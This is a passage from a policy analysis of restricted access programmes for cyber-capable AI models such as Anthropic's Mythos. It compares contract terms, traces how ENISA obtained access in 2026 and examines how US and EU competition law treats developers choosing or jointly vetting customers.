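A better contract could have reduced the damage even if the two sides never agreed on weapons or surveillance. It could have listed the prohibited uses before the Pentagon came to depend on the model and named someone to decide unclear cases quickly. It could also have given both sides a transition period if they couldn't agree, so that the Pentagon could move to another supplier in an orderly way.

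### How the three kinds of terms compare

The table uses OpenAI's and Anthropic's cyber programmes for developer-set terms, SAIL for member-set terms, and GSA's agreements and final clause for buyer-set terms.

| | Developer-set | Member-set | Buyer-set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment | OpenAI can add conditions at its sole discretion | Members vote, and a dissenter can keep its rights under the old terms | GSA writes the clause, and officers may add it to existing contracts |
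| Reporting | OpenAI's participants report suspected misuse and changed facts immediately | A patent owner gives written notice before most suspensions | The supplier reports violations and incidents within 72 hours, and harmful changes within seven days |
| Expiry | No general end date in the public rules | Licences granted are permanent; licences received usually end on exit | OpenAI's agreement ends on 31 December 2028 |
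| Expulsion | At OpenAI's discretion, or after activity that Anthropic judges to violate its policies | Only on the listed grounds | The government can suspend use at any time |
| Exit | Access ends, and the main contract governs what else the customer owes | A member keeps some rights if it has paid for three years and leaves voluntarily | An agency can stop buying, since it has no minimum purchase |

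An agency's freedom to stop buying is less useful if switching models is difficult. GSA's clause partly addresses this by covering data portability, which lets the agency take its records to a new supplier. The agency would still have to rewrite and test its prompts for the new model, because instructions that work well with Claude may not work as well with ChatGPT.

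## Who is left out, and does competition law allow it?

Project Glasswing's first members were mostly large American technology companies. Small firms, hospitals, utilities and nearly everyone outside the United States had to wait. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing a Mythos model by September 2026, five months after the programme began. Competition law probably lets a developer choose its customers this way if it acts alone and doesn't dominate its market. The law is much stricter with developers that agree among themselves whom to admit. No public complaint or investigation appears to have tested either point for a restricted model.

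### Who got in first

The 12 launch partners Anthropic named, including itself, were ten technology companies, one bank and one nonprofit foundation. All are headquartered in the United States, and none is a hospital or a utility. Info.sk's *Anthropic ponúkol EÚ prístup k svojmu obávanému AI modelu Mythos* (2026) reported about 40 early partners and named only one outside the United States, the UK's AISI.

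| Group | What it gained | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Large software makers | Time to fix their products before attackers had a similar model | Very little |
| Banks | JPMorganChase had access from April | Most others depended on later rounds or a competitor's warning |
| Smaller security firms | An open application route to Mythos from October | Six months that larger rivals had already used |
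| Open-source maintainers | Flaw reports, donations and later a scanning service | People to write the patches |
| Hospitals and utilities | Some places from June, and repaired software from others | Staff and money to use the model well |
| Organisations outside the US | Places in more than 15 countries from June | Protection from a US order that cut them off days later |

Exclusion harms some of these groups more than others. If Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, a hospital outside the programme gets the fix too, but nobody else will check the hospital's own badly configured remote login. A small security firm loses customers as well as protection if a competitor can offer tests that it can't.

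A place in the programme isn't enough for organisations that lack the money or technical skill to use such a model, a problem noted in the letter that Josh Gottheimer's office published in May. A rural hospital with one IT manager, for example, would gain more from a finished report than from access to the model.

### How ENISA got access

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview |
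| Late May | Anthropic offers ENISA access after weeks of talks |
| 1 June | The European Commission confirms the offer, with terms still open |
| 12 June | The US order stops foreign access |
| 26 June | The US restores Mythos 5 to a list of American institutions |
| 30 June | The US withdraws the controls |
| 10 September | The Commission confirms that ENISA is testing Mythos 5 |

Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos* prematurely treated the offer as access, and another report in June said that ENISA had lost its access because of the US order. But Business Standard's later *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) says that the offer began months of argument over the type and scope of access. ENISA therefore probably lost the prospect of an account in June, not a working account.

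According to Diena.lt's *„Anthropic“ suteikė ES prieigą prie DI modelio „Mythos*, one open question was what access Anthropic would get to EU systems through Mythos. The EU had good reason to settle this first, because an agency's prompts can reveal its network and the flaws it hasn't fixed. Neither side appears to have published the final terms, so outsiders can't tell how they resolved the question.

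Blame for the delay is also hard to divide, because foreign institutions' status remained uncertain even after the US eased its controls. Semafor reported that European officials and other allies were frustrated at depending on decisions in Washington.

The outcome was partial because ENISA didn't get Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released nine days before the Commission's announcement. One unnamed source told Bloomberg, whose report Business Standard carried, that AISI hadn't received it either. If open-weight models trail the frontier by 4 to 7 months, as AISI estimated, a five-month wait uses up most of the head start that restricted access is meant to give defenders.

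ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026). This second source gives the EU some bargaining power, because an agency with one strong model can hold out for better terms on another.

The EU also has legal powers over models, but they don't give companies access to them. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the AI Act allows the Commission to evaluate models, demand that developers reduce risks and, in extreme cases, "restrict, withdraw or even recall" them (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission could learn from an evaluation how dangerous a model is, but that wouldn't entitle a European power company to use the model on its own code. A recall would take the model away from defenders who already had it.

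### One developer choosing its customers

American law generally lets a company refuse a customer. The main limit is Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the principal federal competition statute, which prohibits gaining or keeping a monopoly by improper means. An excluded company would have to show that the developer had monopoly power, or was dangerously close to it, and that the refusal helped to create or protect that power.

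The Supreme Court has condemned very few refusals to deal. In the best-known case, *Aspen Skiing* (1985), a ski company ended a profitable joint ticket with its smaller rival. A security firm that a developer expelled after years of profitable business might compare itself to that rival. A hospital that never had access, and doesn't compete with the developer, would find that comparison much harder to make.

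Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits abuse of a dominant position. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026) explain that dominance is lawful in itself but brings a "special responsibility" not to distort competition. The guidelines deal separately with two kinds of case that could matter here.

**Refusal to supply.** *Refusal to Deal in the European Union*, by Kloub and Dainesi Signoret, describes the classic case, in which a dominant company denies a competitor something it built for its own business. Under the *Bronner* judgment, the company has to share it only in very limited circumstances, notably when the competitor can't do without it.

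In its *Android Auto* judgment of February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice dropped that requirement for a platform that a dominant company had developed for others to use as well. Paul Weiss' *ECJ Hands Down Landmark Decision on Access Restriction Abuses* describes access restriction as a new category of abuse.

An excluded security firm would argue that the *Android Auto* test applies because Anthropic built Mythos for customers to use. But lawyers disagree about how broadly the judgment applies. *Landmark Judgment in Refusal to Deal Doctrine* argues that it should apply only to digital platform markets, and Stylianou (2026), in *Platform and infrastructure competition after Android Auto*, thinks the Court may have moved "too far too fast". A model that answers requests is not obviously a platform in the same sense as software that connects apps to a car.

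Even under the easier test, a company can justify a refusal if access would endanger the platform's security or integrity. This defence doesn't fit restricted models well, because a misused exploit endangers hospitals more than the developer's platform. A developer could rely on a broader safety defence, but it might not succeed. The toolmaker Hilti argued that rivals' nails were unsafe in its nail guns, and an EU court rejected that defence in 1991 because public authorities existed to deal with unsafe products. A developer has a better argument than Hilti had, because it is restricting its own product.

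The most plausible complaint would come from a security firm that competes with the developer's own service. If Anthropic refused a rival scanning company access to Mythos without a good reason, the rival could argue that Anthropic was protecting its own product, Claude Security. The rival would still have to prove that Anthropic is dominant, which is difficult while OpenAI and Google also offer restricted cyber models.

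A developer also has a stronger defence when a government orders the exclusion. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) notes that developers who pause work because the law requires it don't violate US antitrust law. The same reasoning should protect a developer that obeys an export order. It less clearly protects one that only agrees to a government request, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6.

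### Rivals inside one group

Glasswing brought together companies that compete in cloud services and in security, and expected them to share what they learned. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and Article 101 of the EU treaty is its rough equivalent. Both can apply to exchanges of commercially sensitive information.

Sharing a warning that a certain version of a server is open to attack should carry little legal risk. Two security firms would take a serious legal risk if they used a partners' meeting to discuss what they would charge for Mythos-based tests. A flaw report can fall between these cases if it accidentally discloses business plans. For example, if a company reports a bug in a product it hasn't announced, competitors may learn what it intends to sell.

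Partners can avoid most of this by giving each recipient only the details it needs. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 also exempts some sharing of cyber threat information from antitrust liability, though it was not meant to cover prices or customer lists. Congress gave the law an end date, so partners should check that it is still in force.

### Developers agreeing on common rules

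Common admission rules would save applicants from proving the same facts to several developers, and would stop an applicant rejected by one developer from trying another. But they carry the most legal risk of the options, because they involve an agreement between competitors.

American courts condemn some such agreements as illegal "per se", without examining their effects. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a safety justification is unlikely to save an agreement that a court sees as a bare restriction on output.

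| What the developers do | Likely treatment in the US |
|---|---|
| One takes banks and the other takes hospitals | Illegal per se, as a division of customers |
| They fix a common price for restricted access | Illegal per se |
| They agree to refuse the same applicants | High risk, with the test depending on the facts |
| They develop a common identity check, and each makes its own decisions | Probably the rule of reason |
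| Each copies the other's published rules without any understanding between them | No agreement, so no violation of Section 1 |

Developers could try to justify an agreement under Article 101 by showing that it brings benefits, gives customers a fair share of them, goes no further than necessary and leaves enough competition. A common identity check might meet these conditions, but a shared blacklist would be harder to defend because one mistake could shut an honest testing firm out of every leading model.

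An outside auditor might reduce the risk. Felstead considers a scheme in which one auditor tests several developers' models and all of them pause when any model fails. He thinks the scheme could still work like an agreement to restrict output, but that the auditor's independence and objective tests would help the developers argue that the rule of reason should apply. By analogy, an admissions auditor should report whether an applicant meets a published standard and leave each developer free to admit an applicant that doesn't.

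### What the research exemption doesn't cover

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act partly protects US research and production ventures. Courts must judge a qualifying venture under the rule of reason, and a venture that notifies the government can limit damages to the actual loss instead of triple that amount. The Act also covers organisations that develop technical standards.

That protection is partial, as Holland & Knight points out, and doesn't make an unreasonable agreement lawful. The Act's definition of a venture also excludes most marketing and distribution agreements, and deciding who may use a finished model looks much more like distribution than research. Two developers could probably use the Act for joint work on detecting stolen accounts, but probably not for a joint list of customers.

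There is also little official guidance. The US antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2024. In September 2026, a senior US official said that enforcers needed to hear more about possible AI safety collaborations before deciding whether such collaborations were a problem, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

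### Has anyone complained?

The nearest case concerns the pace of AI development. On 18 September, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, seeking to represent paying subscribers nationwide. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, they allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow development after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on 12 September and the other companies' leaders endorsed it the same day.

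The plaintiffs object to companies acting together, but not to one company slowing down for safety or to companies asking the government for an exemption, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026). On that reasoning, Anthropic could restrict access to Mythos by itself but couldn't agree with OpenAI on a shared list of who gets access.

Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. The court must decide whether those statements amount to an agreement. Developers who publicly praise each other's admission rules can still expect a plaintiff to quote them.

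The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed an investigation of several AI companies on 30 September, but it concerns risks to consumers. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) distinguishes it from the FTC's 2024 inquiry into partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies. According to *Bundeskartellamt nimmt Apple und Amazon weiter ins Visier* (Nicolas, 2026), the main cases in the German competition authority's latest annual report involve Amazon, Apple, Google, Temu and Vodafone.

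The lack of a public complaint is weak evidence that exclusion is lawful. Authorities can investigate in private, and a firm that still hopes to be admitted has little reason to sue the developer.

### A small group or a wider one?

The best argument for starting with few participants is that some repairs protect everyone. When the maker of a widely used operating system fixes a flaw, millions of people without access to the model benefit. Each additional participant also raises the risk of a leak and adds to the maintainers' backlog.

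The best argument for wider access is that a software maker can't fix a hospital's own security mistakes. Old equipment, in-house programs and weak passwords differ between organisations, so someone has to look for them locally. The defenders with the fewest staff may benefit most from a model that does some of this work. They also need access most urgently, because attackers will be able to use a comparable open-weight model without anyone's approval once one is released.

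Both arguments are sound, but they apply at different times. A small group makes sense for the first few weeks, while the makers of shared software repair the worst flaws. The case for keeping the group small weakens as those repairs reach users and other models catch up. A developer should therefore announce at the start when it will widen access, and explain any delay. Public cybersecurity agencies should get access early, since they can warn thousands of organisations that will never join the group.

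### Safeguards for those outside

| Safeguard | What it gives applicants | Security cost | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Time to gather evidence, and a way to spot unequal treatment | Fraudsters learn which documents to forge | Almost none once written |
| Reasons for refusal | A chance to correct a mistake | Too much detail could reveal how the checks work | Short, if the developer uses standard reasons |
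| Limits on information exchange | Less commercial advantage for insiders | A cautious lawyer might hold up an urgent warning | None, if urgent warnings are exempt |
| Places for small organisations | Access that doesn't depend on size | Weaker protection of keys and devices | Time to help with the set-up |
| Independent review | A decision by someone other than the developer | One more person sees confidential evidence | A week or two for the applicant who appeals |

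Published criteria and brief reasons for refusal are worth having in every programme because they have few drawbacks. An honest applicant who reads "We could not confirm your company registration" knows what to fix, while a fraudster learns very little. If the refusal is based on secret intelligence, the developer can withhold that intelligence from the applicant and show it to the reviewer.

Suppose a developer has 150 places and reserves 30 for small hospitals, utilities and open-source projects. It should hold those 30 to the same security requirements as the rest, because thieves would know to try them first if the requirements were lower. It should also help pay for their hardware keys, training and use of the model. An organisation that still can't protect direct access could have an approved security firm run the model for it.

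An independent reviewer should be able to order a new decision within a fixed time, but shouldn't grant access without the developer's security checks. Other applicants can be admitted while the appeal is pending.

Public authorities need more specific terms. A developer could publish a standard agreement for cybersecurity agencies that states who holds their data, how much of their systems the developer may see and whether access includes new versions. ENISA and Anthropic spent the summer negotiating the scope of access to one model, and the next version came out before the Commission could announce the result.
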